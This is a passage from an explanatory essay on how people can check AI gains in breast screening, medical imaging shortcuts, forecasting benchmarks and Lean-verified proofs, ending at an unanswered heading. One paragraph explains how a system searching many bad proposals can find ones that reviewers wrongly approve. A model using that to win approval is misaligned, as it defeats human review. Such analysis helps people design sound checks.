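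*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (Salim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reported 36 biopsy-confirmed cancers among the 559 women who had an MRI after AI selected them, or 64 per 1,000 scans. An earlier Dutch trial, DENSE, instead chose women with extremely dense breasts, the usual warning sign, and found 16.5 per 1,000.

The main results, published on 30 November 2026, count late detection, meaning an interval cancer, an invasive tumour larger than 15 millimetres or a cancer that had reached the lymph nodes. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that, over 27 months, cancer was detected late in 26.1 per 1,000 women without the extra scan and 4.8 per 1,000 with it. These rates represent only about 20 cases among the trial's 1,315 women, but the difference is large.

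All the women in the trial had high AI scores and only the MRI scan was randomised, so the fivefold difference shows what MRI can do for these women. The evidence that AI chose the right women comes from other comparisons. Gudmundsson (2026), in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*, reports that late detection affected just under 3 per 1,000 women with low scores. Women with high scores who didn't have an MRI thus had roughly nine times that risk, although radiologists had judged all the mammograms normal. Gudmundsson adds that researchers still need longer follow-up to know whether the extra scans save lives.

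We can't yet tell how much of this is insight. One of the three models looks for suspicious signs, and a radiologist might recognise some of them on a second look. Salim and colleagues planned to test this by having radiologists re-read the high-scoring mammograms. If the radiologists then found most of the 36 cancers, the software would have been doing what radiologists do at their best, but if they found few, it would have been using information that radiologists can't use.

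### Sex and heart risk in the retina

Eye doctors did not know that a photograph of the retina reveals whether a patient is male or female. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs via Deep Learning*, trained a network at Google on photographs from more than 280,000 patients. It distinguished male from female patients with an AUC of 0.97 on patients who were not in the training data. Doctors don't need this prediction, but it is an unusually clean test because each patient's sex is already on file.

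The same network predicted heart attacks and other major cardiac events within five years with an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.72 for a standard risk calculator that uses facts such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol. The network could also estimate age, blood pressure and smoking from the photograph, so it may have predicted heart disease largely from risk factors that doctors already knew about. Estimating them from a photograph of the eye was new, but the result is no evidence that the network had learned more about the heart than doctors knew.

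A test at a different hospital suggests that the network's ability to recognise sex depends on real anatomy. In *Predicting Sex from Retinal Fundus Photographs Using Automated Deep Learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) trained another model, which was right 86.5% of the time on new photographs from its original source and 78.6% of the time on photographs from an eye hospital. Most of that drop came from patients with disease in the fovea, the centre of the retina. In healthy eyes the model was right 85.4% of the time, so it probably uses the fovea in some way.

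Researchers now know some of the other differences. Delavari, Özturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Explainability, and the Scientific Method*, studied which parts of the image influenced a network and listed 14 possible differences between male and female eyes. They tested all 14 on one set of photographs, then tested the nine that passed on another set, where five passed again. For example, men's retinas had longer and more branched blood vessels and a darker area around the optic nerve. These differences may not account for all of the network's accuracy, but people can now measure them without the network.

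### Race in X-rays

Neural networks can predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists can't do, and how the networks do it is still not fully explained. *AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) reports AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99 for X-rays, and the networks also worked on images from other hospitals. The researchers tested the obvious explanations, but body mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and breast density and the pattern of diseases each gave 0.61. The networks even succeeded on images filtered until a radiologist could no longer recognise them as X-rays.

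The way hospitals take chest X-rays may partly explain how neural networks recognize a patient's race in them. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition Parameters Influence AI Recognition of Race in Chest X-Rays*, found that technical settings influenced the networks' predictions and that these settings differed between groups of patients in the original data. A diagnostic system could therefore treat groups differently based on something no radiologist can see in the image.

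### Knee pain that standard grading left unexplained

Doctors grade knee arthritis from X-rays, but some patients have much more pain than their grade suggests. This is more common among Black patients. In *An Algorithmic Approach to Reducing Unexplained Pain Disparities in Underserved Populations*, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict patients' reported pain instead of a doctor's grade. Training it on doctors' grades would have reproduced the grading system's omissions.

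In patients whose data were not used to train the network, the standard grade accounted for 9% of the difference in pain between Black patients and others, and the network's prediction accounted for 43%. The researchers could not say exactly which features the network used. The result suggests that part of the unexplained pain has a physical cause in the knee that the grading system misses.

If X-rays reveal race, however, a network could predict pain partly by identifying which group a patient belongs to. A useful check is whether it can identify which of a patient's two knees hurts more, since race, hospital and scanner are the same for both.

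Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) showed how serious this problem can be in *The Risk of Shortcutting in Deep Learning Algorithms for Medical Imaging Research*. They trained networks on knee X-rays from the same research project to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. Knees presumably don't contain this information, but the networks could recognise things such as the patient's sex, race and clinic, which correlate with what people eat and drink.

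### Knowledge or shortcut?

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data for a reason unrelated to the disease. *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a clear example. The researchers trained a network on X-rays from two hospital systems, one where about 34% of the X-rays showed pneumonia and another where only about 1% did. A network could tell the two systems apart almost perfectly, partly from the metal markers that technicians place in the picture to show left and right.

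A rule that ignored the lungs and rated every X-ray from the first hospital system as more suspicious than those from the second had an AUC of 0.861. The trained network reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems, only 0.07 higher. On X-rays from a third system, its AUC fell to 0.815. The network had learned something about pneumonia, but less than the first test suggested.

Tests at other hospitals work because they break the link between the shortcut and the disease. A network can't use a particular metal marker to detect pneumonia in a hospital that doesn't use that marker, but pneumonia itself looks much the same everywhere. These tests can still mislead. If hospitals everywhere use portable scanners for their sickest patients, a network that recognises portable scanners will pass. A network that has learned what the disease looks like may also do worse at a new hospital just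 because the images look different.

Researchers can check whether a model relies on a known shortcut by testing it on cases where the shortcut doesn't help. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) did this in *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture Using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*. Their network detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78 and could identify the scanner model perfectly. When they tested it on patients with and without fractures who were matched on age, sex, scanner and other such details, the AUC fell to 0.52, hardly better than guessing. This method is stricter than a test at one other hospital, but it covers only the shortcuts that researchers have thought of and recorded.

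### What a second look can settle

When AI marks a possible growth during a colonoscopy, the doctor can look at that spot and usually see whether it is one. The same is true of most tumours visible on a mammogram. A second look works because the doctor knows what a growth or a tumour looks like and had only failed to notice it. A laboratory can then examine the tissue, but the doctor can reject many false alarms without a laboratory test.

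If AI flags a mammogram on which doctors see nothing, a second look can't settle whether the AI is right. A radiologist who re-reads it will probably call it normal again, whether or not the woman has cancer. Asking more radiologists won't help if none of them can see the sign, because they will all make the same error and voting can't correct it. They also can't tell whether the AI is using real knowledge or a shortcut, since they see only an unexplained score either way.

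Evidence about the patient has to settle it instead, such as an MRI scan followed by a biopsy, or a diagnosis some years later, and one patient is rarely enough. In ScreenTrustMRI, about 94% of the high-scoring women who had a scan were not diagnosed with cancer as a result, but this doesn't make their scores wrong. The software had identified a group at high risk, so researchers could test it only by counting cancers across the group. They also needed to follow women with low scores, because biopsies only reveal cancer in people already suspected of having it.

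This kind of evidence is slow to collect. ScreenTrustMRI enrolled its first women in April 2021, and its main results appeared more than five years later. Software changes faster than that, and the Norwegian study already tested a newer version of Transpara than MASAI did. Researchers can save time by running a new version on old scans from patients whose outcomes they already know, as the Norwegian study did. But old scans can't show how doctors would respond to the new scores, or whether an MRI at the time would have found cancer in a woman the software flagged.

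## In forecasting, where does the accuracy of AI come from?

The best AI systems now forecast world events about as well as the best people. Most of the accuracy that researchers can trace comes from reading more than a person has time for, averaging several attempts and correcting a few systematic errors. There is little sign so far that these systems understand world affairs in a way that experts don't.

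### The gap with professional forecasters

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments for bots, programs that developers build to answer questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Ten professional forecasters, known as Pros, answer some of the same questions, and the bots can't see their answers. Metaculus then compares the Pros' combined forecasts with the combined forecasts of ten leading bots.

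On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the Pros' probability. For example, the score is about −20 if the bots gave 57% to something that happened and the Pros gave it 70%. Metaculus published the ranges for the first five seasons in the table, and the range for the last season is an estimate from the reported p-value.

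| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 |

The Pros won the latest season by 0.26 points per question, after winning by 20 in mid-2025. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives a p-value of 0.935, so two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 94% of the time. This doesn't prove that the teams are equal, because the result is also consistent with a lead of several points for either side. Individual Pros also remain ahead of most bots. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

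### ForecastBench and its critics

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and are about events such as elections. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of the superforecasters' median forecast. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on the market questions.

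Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected that the human forecasts all date from July 2024. The company's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although their usual method depends on both discussion and updating. It also criticizes some of the "market" questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, for requiring a sports database more than judgment.

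The institute had already listed the age of the human forecasts among its caveats, and had described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. For now, the Metaculus tournaments partly answer the first objection, because the Pros there forecast new questions each season and the result is also close to a tie. The tournaments can't show how well a team of superforecasters would do if its members could argue with each other for weeks.

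### Could the systems be copying the market?

For each market question, ForecastBench shows forecasters the latest price from when it compiled the question set, ten days before forecasts are due. A price of 36 cents on a contract that pays a dollar implies a probability of about 36%. Good Judgment pointed out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen, and asked whether the leading systems do much more than repeat those prices.

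In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) worked out what a forecaster would score by submitting the price unchanged. The scale is based on the square root of the Brier score. A perfect forecaster scores 100, and someone who always answers 50% scores about 50.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| The institute's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
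| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

About three quarters of the leaderboard entries did no better than copying the prices. The objection therefore applies to most AI systems, but copying alone can't explain Cassi's score. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and some cited them when explaining their forecasts.

Dominus also compared 527 forecasters with a harder standard, the market price on the day forecasts were due. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median did significantly better than the market, and neither result remains significant after correcting for the number of tests. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had already singled them out. But the institute had singled out Cassi because it was leading the same table, so its lead could still be partly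 luck. The superforecasters' score is based on only 57 market questions.

Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test that compared an AI system's forecasts of US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions with the market's. The system did about as well as the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters did better in September 2025, when they put the chance of a rate cut at 100% while the market stayed in the low 90s. The cut came, but since the market also put its probability above 90%, the result is weak evidence about who understands the Fed better.

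Regular trading profits would be stronger evidence that an AI system has insight the market lacks. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports that one founder claimed to have turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. However, founders who lost money would be less likely to publicize their results, and a system can also profit by reacting to news faster than other traders, without interpreting it any better.

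### How a leading system works

The investment firm Bridgewater has described its own system in unusual detail. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, explain that it answers a question in four steps:

1. Several AI agents separately search the news. Each decides what to look up, and uses what it finds to choose its next search.
2. Each agent writes out its reasoning and gives a probability.
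3. A supervisor, which is another AI agent, looks for points on which the agents disagree, runs more searches to settle them, and produces a combined forecast.
4. A formula moves the combined forecast away from 50%.

On 498 ForecastBench questions, the system had a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for the superforecasters and 0.145 for the public. OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.122 by itself. The difference between the system and the superforecasters is too small to show which is better.

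**Searching** adds information. The Brier score improved from 0.123 without search to 0.114 when the agents could search as they liked. The last two steps account for most of the remaining improvement to 0.108. The benefit of searching depends heavily on how the agents do it. With the weaker of two search services and only three queries fixed in advance, the score was 0.122, hardly better than without search. This may be why some earlier studies found that search didn't help.

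The benefit was larger on questions from prediction markets, where recent news matters more:

| Brier score on market questions | Without the market price | With the market price |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Agents search freely | 0.085 | 0.075 |

The market price alone scored 0.096. This price reflects much of the news that traders have read, so it partly replaces search, but the system did best when it had both.

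These tests used past events, so a search could turn up an article that gave away the answer. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of search results contained some information from after the cutoff date. When they tested the system on markets that were still open, where such leaks are impossible, it was competitive with the market, though on a modest number of questions.

**Averaging independent forecasts** mainly reduces noise. One run may miss an important article or use the wrong historical rate when another does not. A simple average proved hard to beat. When Alur and colleagues had a model read all the forecasts and combine them into one, it did worse than the average because it gave outliers too much weight. The supervisor avoids this by checking facts instead of choosing between forecasts, so it reduces noise and adds some information.

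**The final correction**, called Platt scaling, deals with a systematic error. Language models tend to hedge, for instance by answering 60% when the evidence supports 85%. Platt scaling converts the forecast to odds and moves them further from even. If it squares the odds, a forecast of 60% becomes 69% and one of 80% becomes 94%, while 50% stays the same. This adds no information, because the system still ranks events in the same order of likelihood.

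### More information is not necessarily more insight

An AI system can gain information, in the statistical sense, just by reading a document that nobody else had time to find. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) describes how a bot from Preseen, a company he works with, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. He estimates that an AI system can do in half an hour research that would take him a week.

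This is deeper search, because a skilled forecaster who saw the election results would immediately agree that they mattered. De Neufville thinks AI still has worse judgment than people, but that judgment matters less than he used to believe. People often rely on judgment because they don't have time to look up how often similar events have happened, and AI can look this up for almost every part of a forecast.

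The bot makers' experience also suggests that research matters more than reasoning. Metaculus surveyed them after the spring 2026 tournament and advised them to work more on how their bots gather information than on how the bots reason. The advice rests on 48 bots and fairly weak correlations. But that tournament was the first in which none of Metaculus's own bots, which all use the same simple prompt and a summary of the news, reached the top ten.

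Bridgewater's system did worse than the market on a harder set of questions about politics, economics and technology, with a Brier score of 0.126 against 0.111. Yet combining its forecasts with the market price gave better results than the price alone. Alur and colleagues take this as evidence that the system had information the market lacked. It may have, but averaging can also help when two forecasters know the same things and make different random errors. Market prices can be noisy too, so we can't tell from the improvement which explanation is right.

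### Why ten bots beat 274

In the spring tournament, small teams of bots forecast better than the best single bot. Teams of two to ten scored around −2 against the Pros, while the best bot scored −4.5. Metaculus found that results got worse as teams grew beyond ten, until they levelled off at around 50 bots. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the −0.26 of the top ten. If bots differed only in their random errors, combining more of them should have made the forecasts better.

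Independent noise can't be the main reason for the large team's poor score, because the median of 274 forecasts should contain very little of it. The weaker bots must have had less information or made some of the same errors. The median may also have been too close to 50%, as the untrained forecasters' averages were, and a correction like Bridgewater's might have helped.

Luck is unlikely to explain the smaller team's lead, because Metaculus chooses the ten bots by their results on questions that the Pros don't answer. The best bots therefore seem to have an advantage that the others can't match by becoming steadier. Judging by their developers' descriptions, much of that advantage is probably better research.

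### One model, five ways of keeping score

Researchers can also study the sources of accuracy by training the same model in different ways. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained five versions of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, each with a different scoring rule. The training used reinforcement learning on 7,076 questions about past news events. The model received summaries of news from before each event and made eight attempts at each question. The researchers then tested the five versions on 965 other questions.

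Under all five rules, a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving its honest probability, but the penalties for mistakes differ. If an event happens, lowering the forecast from 10% to 1% increases the Brier penalty only from 0.81 to 0.98. Under the log score, which uses the logarithm of the probability, the penalty doubles from 2.3 to 4.6. The spherical score is more like the Brier score. Of the two beta scores, Beta(2,8) puts more weight on errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on errors near 50%.

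The researchers then split each version's improvement over the original model into bias, noise and information. The percentages are shares of the original model's estimated Brier score, and a negative number means the version became noisier.

| Rule used in training | Brier score | Gain from less bias | Gain from less noise | Gain from more information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | | | |
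| Log | 0.165 | 6.1% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| Brier | 0.165 | 5.8% | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 6.4% | −0.4% | 2.2% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 6.6% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 3.7% | −1.6% | 3.7% |

The largest gain under every rule came from reducing bias. After training, the models gave low probabilities much more often, which suits questions where only about 28% of the events happened. For human superforecasters, by contrast, the largest part of their advantage came from less noise.

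The versions trained on the log and Brier scores were almost equally accurate, but for different reasons. Apart from the reduction in bias, the log version gained mostly from less noise, and the Brier version gained almost entirely from more information. This difference persisted when the researchers trained each version three times.

Every version read the same news summaries, so it isn't obvious where the Brier version's extra information came from. It may have learned to use the summaries better. Or the log version may have extracted just as much information but become more cautious, because its training penalized confident mistakes so heavily. The statistical model can count such caution as both less noise and less information, so the split alone can't show which explanation is right. In the repeated training runs, the two versions were equally good on average at ranking likely events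 above unlikely ones, which fits the second explanation.

The study also allows a more direct measurement of noise, because each version answered every test question five times. Taking the median of the five answers improved the original model's average Brier score from 0.186 to 0.179, the log version's from 0.165 to 0.163, and the Brier version's from 0.165 to 0.161. Random variation between answers therefore worsened the original model's score by about 0.007, plus whatever effect remained after taking the median. Training on outcomes improved the score by about 0.021, so other changes contributed more than the reduction in random variation.

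### Errors that the models share

Averaging works less well when forecasters make the same mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 questions with known outcomes to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three old models that couldn't search for news. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. By the standard formula, three forecasters with this correlation are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent ones.

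The correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors makes them look more alike than they are, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the models share the same outcomes. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and give unrelated answers that vary around 50% with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. If half of the events happen, their errors have a correlation of about 0.96. Comparing 0.77 with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for people could therefore be misleading, unless those studies used similar questions and calculations.

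The direction of the errors is better evidence that the models share a problem. All three overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points, so averaging their forecasts would leave an error of about 11 points. The models may have learned some of this bias from people. They overestimated most on the same topics as Metaculus users had before ChatGPT was released, although Spiro could compare only five topics.

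Newer systems that search the news may share fewer of these errors, or they may share new ones because they read the same articles. Several of the leading bots on Metaculus use OpenAI's models and the same news service, AskNews. The developer of one bot added Grok to the bot's set of models partly because Grok's forecasts are less similar to those of the other models. When several AI systems agree on a surprising forecast, we should check how much they have in common before treating their forecasts as independent evidence.

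### What outcomes can settle

Outcomes can settle which forecaster is more accurate if there are enough questions and the answers arrive soon. Metaculus's spring questions all had answers by May 2026, but the 99 that both teams answered left a margin of error of ±3.6 points. To reduce it to ±1 point, Metaculus would need about 1,300 questions of the same kind. ForecastBench can reach such numbers because each of its rounds has 500 questions.

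Questions with longer horizons take much longer to score. Superforecasters answered 90 market questions for ForecastBench in July 2024, and only 57 had counted towards the scores by August 2026. Some ForecastBench questions close as late as 2050.

Forecasts of rare events are hard to score even when the outcomes are known quickly. Suppose experts give each of 20 unrelated disasters a 1% chance of happening this year, and an AI system gives each of them 5%. The chance that none will happen is 82% if the experts are right, and still 36% if the AI system is right. A year without a disaster favours the experts by a factor of only about 2.3. It would take 73 such forecasts, all without a disaster, to favour them by a factor of 20. If the forecasts are about a single event in 2050, we can't collect that evidence.

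People can sometimes find a mistake sooner, for example when a system's forecasts contradict each other, but fully consistent forecasts can still be wrong. A good record on short questions is some reason to take a system's bold forecasts seriously. But a system can earn that record by reading the news thoroughly and remembering that most things don't change, and neither skill is much evidence that it can recognise the rare occasion when something will.

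## Which kind of gain can people check?

People can check a gain in consistency by carefully redoing a sample of the work. They can usually check a gain from deeper search by looking at what the machine found. Insight is the hardest to check, because looking again doesn't help. To check an insight, people need outcomes that arrive soon, evidence that lets them verify the answer without understanding it, or enough time to learn the idea themselves.

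### Five ways to check an answer

The easiest answers to check are usually those that come with a certificate, which is evidence that lets people verify the answer quickly. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone given 83 and 97 can multiply them to confirm the answer. Most answers don't come with a certificate, so people also need other ways to check them.

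| Way of checking | Cost | What it can establish | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redo the work with care | Expert time for every case | The answer follows from the experts' own methods | The experts' methods are wrong |
| Wait for the outcome | Months or years, and often many cases | How often the answers are right | The outcome comes too late or never |
| Check a certificate | Usually little, once it exists | The exact claim that the certificate covers | People wanted to know something else |
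| Follow an explanation | Time to study it | The reasons make sense to the reader | The reader misses a flaw or lacks the background |
| Trust a track record | Little per answer, but someone has to build the record | Average accuracy on similar cases | The new case is unlike the old ones |

These methods can lead to different conclusions, as when a biopsy confirms an alarm that a radiologist has dismissed. The biopsy is better evidence, but people have to make many decisions before such evidence is available. A track record also depends on the other methods, because someone first has to find out which past answers were right.

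### What 300 clean checks show

Suppose a machine gives a wrong answer in 1% of cases. The probability that 300 random cases contain no errors is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So if experts carefully redo 300 random cases and find no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. If they check n random cases and find no errors, they can say with the same confidence that the rate is below roughly 3/n.

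At 20 minutes per case, 300 checks take 100 hours, which many organisations could afford. But they reveal very little about rare errors.

| True error rate | Chance that 300 checks find at least one error | Errors in a million cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 10 |

Rare errors can matter more than common ones. A $100 error in one case out of 100 costs an average of $1 per case, while a $10 million disaster in one case out of 100,000 costs an average of $100 per case. To show with the same confidence that such disasters happen in fewer than 1 in 100,000 cases, experts would need to check about 300,000 cases and find none. At 20 minutes each, that is about 50 years of full-time work for one person.

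The calculation also assumes that future cases will resemble the sample. An opponent who knows a system's weakness can deliberately create cases that don't, as the attacks on KataGo showed.

Even a perfect result shows only that the machine agrees with the experts, because they redo the work using their own methods. The machine from the first section follows the experts' rule without slips and is right in 90% of cases. Careful experts would agree with all 300 of its answers, although about 30 would be wrong. The checks would confirm that the machine applies the rule reliably, which is all that a gain in consistency requires. A machine with a perfect rule would do worse on this test, because the experts would count about 30 of its correct answers as errors.

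### Checking what a search found

When a machine's advantage is deeper search, experts can often check its answer without repeating the search. A lawyer can read the few lines that an AI system has flagged in a contract, and a drone pilot can time a new route. The effort of checking depends on the size of the finding, not on how many options the machine examined.

This works much less well when the machine reports that it found nothing. If an AI system reports that a contract of several thousand pages has no flaws, the lawyer has no particular lines to check. One option is to plant some flaws and count how many the system finds, but the system may be better at finding planted flaws than real ones. Claims that something is the best have the same problem. A pilot can confirm that a route is faster than the usual one, but not that it is the fastest possible.

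A deep search can also find mistakes in the check. Suppose reviewers wrongly approve one bad proposal in a thousand. A system that searches through 100,000 bad proposals for one that reviewers will approve has about 100 to choose from. So we can't use the reviewers' error rate on ordinary proposals to estimate how often they would be wrong about proposals that a system selected to win their approval.

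### When the machine and the expert disagree

When a machine disagrees with an expert, the machine may be wrong, or it may have found something the expert missed. Manheim illustrates this with chess programs. In 1970, grandmasters could have measured a program's progress by grading its moves, and this would have worked for decades, until programs began finding better moves than the grandmasters did. The grandmasters would then have graded some of the best moves as mistakes. Chess avoids this problem because people can find out which program is stronger by having the programs play each other.

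Medicine often has no such contest. Manheim points out that if an AI system recommends a treatment that doctors consider harmful, they will reject it and never learn whether it would have worked. They could still find out if someone tested the treatment in a trial. A flagged cancer, by contrast, may show up later whatever the radiologist decided.

Where outcomes are available, people can use each side's record to help decide whom to believe. Suppose a machine is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions and an expert is right on 90%. If their errors are independent, only the machine is right in 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of cases, and only the expert is right in 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%. They therefore disagree in 14% of cases, and the machine is right in 9.5/14, or 68%, of those.

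That figure can hide a large difference between types of cases. Suppose one case in ten is unusual, and the machine is much worse at those:

| | Familiar cases | Unusual cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Machine is right | 98% | 68% | 95% |
| Expert is right | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| They disagree | 11.6% | 35.6% | 14% |
| Machine is right when they disagree | 84% | 19% | 68% |

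When the machine and the expert disagree, we should believe the machine in familiar cases and the expert in unusual ones, even though the machine has the better record overall. Unusual cases are a tenth of all cases but a quarter of the disagreements, so always siding with the machine would often fail where people most need the expert.

The result also depends on the assumption that errors are independent. For the expert and the machine that shared a rule in the first section, the same calculation would give the machine a 66% chance of being right when they disagreed. The true figure was 90%, because they disagreed only when the expert misapplied the rule.

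It is therefore better to record which side was right in past disagreements than to infer this from each side's overall accuracy. The record should separate types of cases and types of disagreement. A machine that is usually right when it raises an alarm may often be wrong when it gives the all-clear. Dividing the record leaves fewer cases of each type, and nobody can divide it by a feature they haven't noticed. Before the attacks on KataGo, nobody would have thought to keep a separate record for Go positions with rings of stones.

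### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has the strongest certificates, because a computer can check a whole proof. In the programming language Lean, a person or an AI system writes out a theorem and its proof in full detail. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. The check doesn't depend on how the proof was found, so it works whether the proof came from an insight or a long search.

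On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had made with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean code and no readable paper (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). The next day, the communities around Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, which human experts check, certified that the code proves the hypothesis. They stated "full confidence" in the proof, although mathematicians can't yet follow it (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

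It therefore took people no more than a day to confirm a result that had escaped the best mathematicians for more than 160 years, and they did so without understanding the argument. ScreenTrustMRI's results, by contrast, took more than five years. How quickly people can check an insight depends on the evidence available in its field, not on how deep the insight is.

Mathematicians had used Lean in this way before AI systems wrote such proofs. Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about one of his results, and a team led by Johan Commelin checked it. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, and made only minor corrections.

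Checking a proof takes less work than finding it, but can still require a powerful computer. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes trying to check Anthropic's 13 million lines of Lean code for Fermat's Last Theorem. His own computer ran out of memory. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled.

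### Does the proof state the right theorem?

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement at the top of the code, but people still have to check that the statement means what they think it means. Buzzard shows how easily such a statement can be wrong with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. The correct version requires a, b and c to be greater than 0, as in the statement that *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) reproduces from Anthropic's code.

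Lean would protect people from that mistake, because nobody could prove the false version. It doesn't protect them when the formal statement is true but weaker than the intended one. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers written by AI, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that in about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything, and a reader would have been wrong to assume so from the words "comes with Lean code".

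Reading the statement can be a lot of work. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in a few lines, but stating the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, in Lean requires more than 10,000 lines of code that Mathlib doesn't yet contain. For a theorem that classifies the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, the definitions alone take about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the code proves it, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

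AI models can compare the formal statement with the written one, but they may make the same errors as the model that wrote it. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) describes this arrangement for Anthropic's disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research that AI has translated into Lean, warns that people still need to check that its formal statements are faithful.

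A correct theorem can also come with an incorrect explanation. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a simple example. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A faulty proof in the paper factors it as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the true value is 1. When a user asked GPT-6 Astra to translate this proof into Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The certificate was sound, but it certified a different argument from the one the user had submitted.

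Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written proof and the Lean code in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In one step, the written paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the Lean code uses five and so proves a weaker bound. Another step uses a different argument. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. But they argue that mathematicians who want to learn from the paper or reuse its intermediate results have to check those results separately. They also prove that no computer program can faithfully translate every ambiguous mathematical text. This result concerns the worst case, and an expert can still compare many individual statements easily.

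### Can the checker be wrong?

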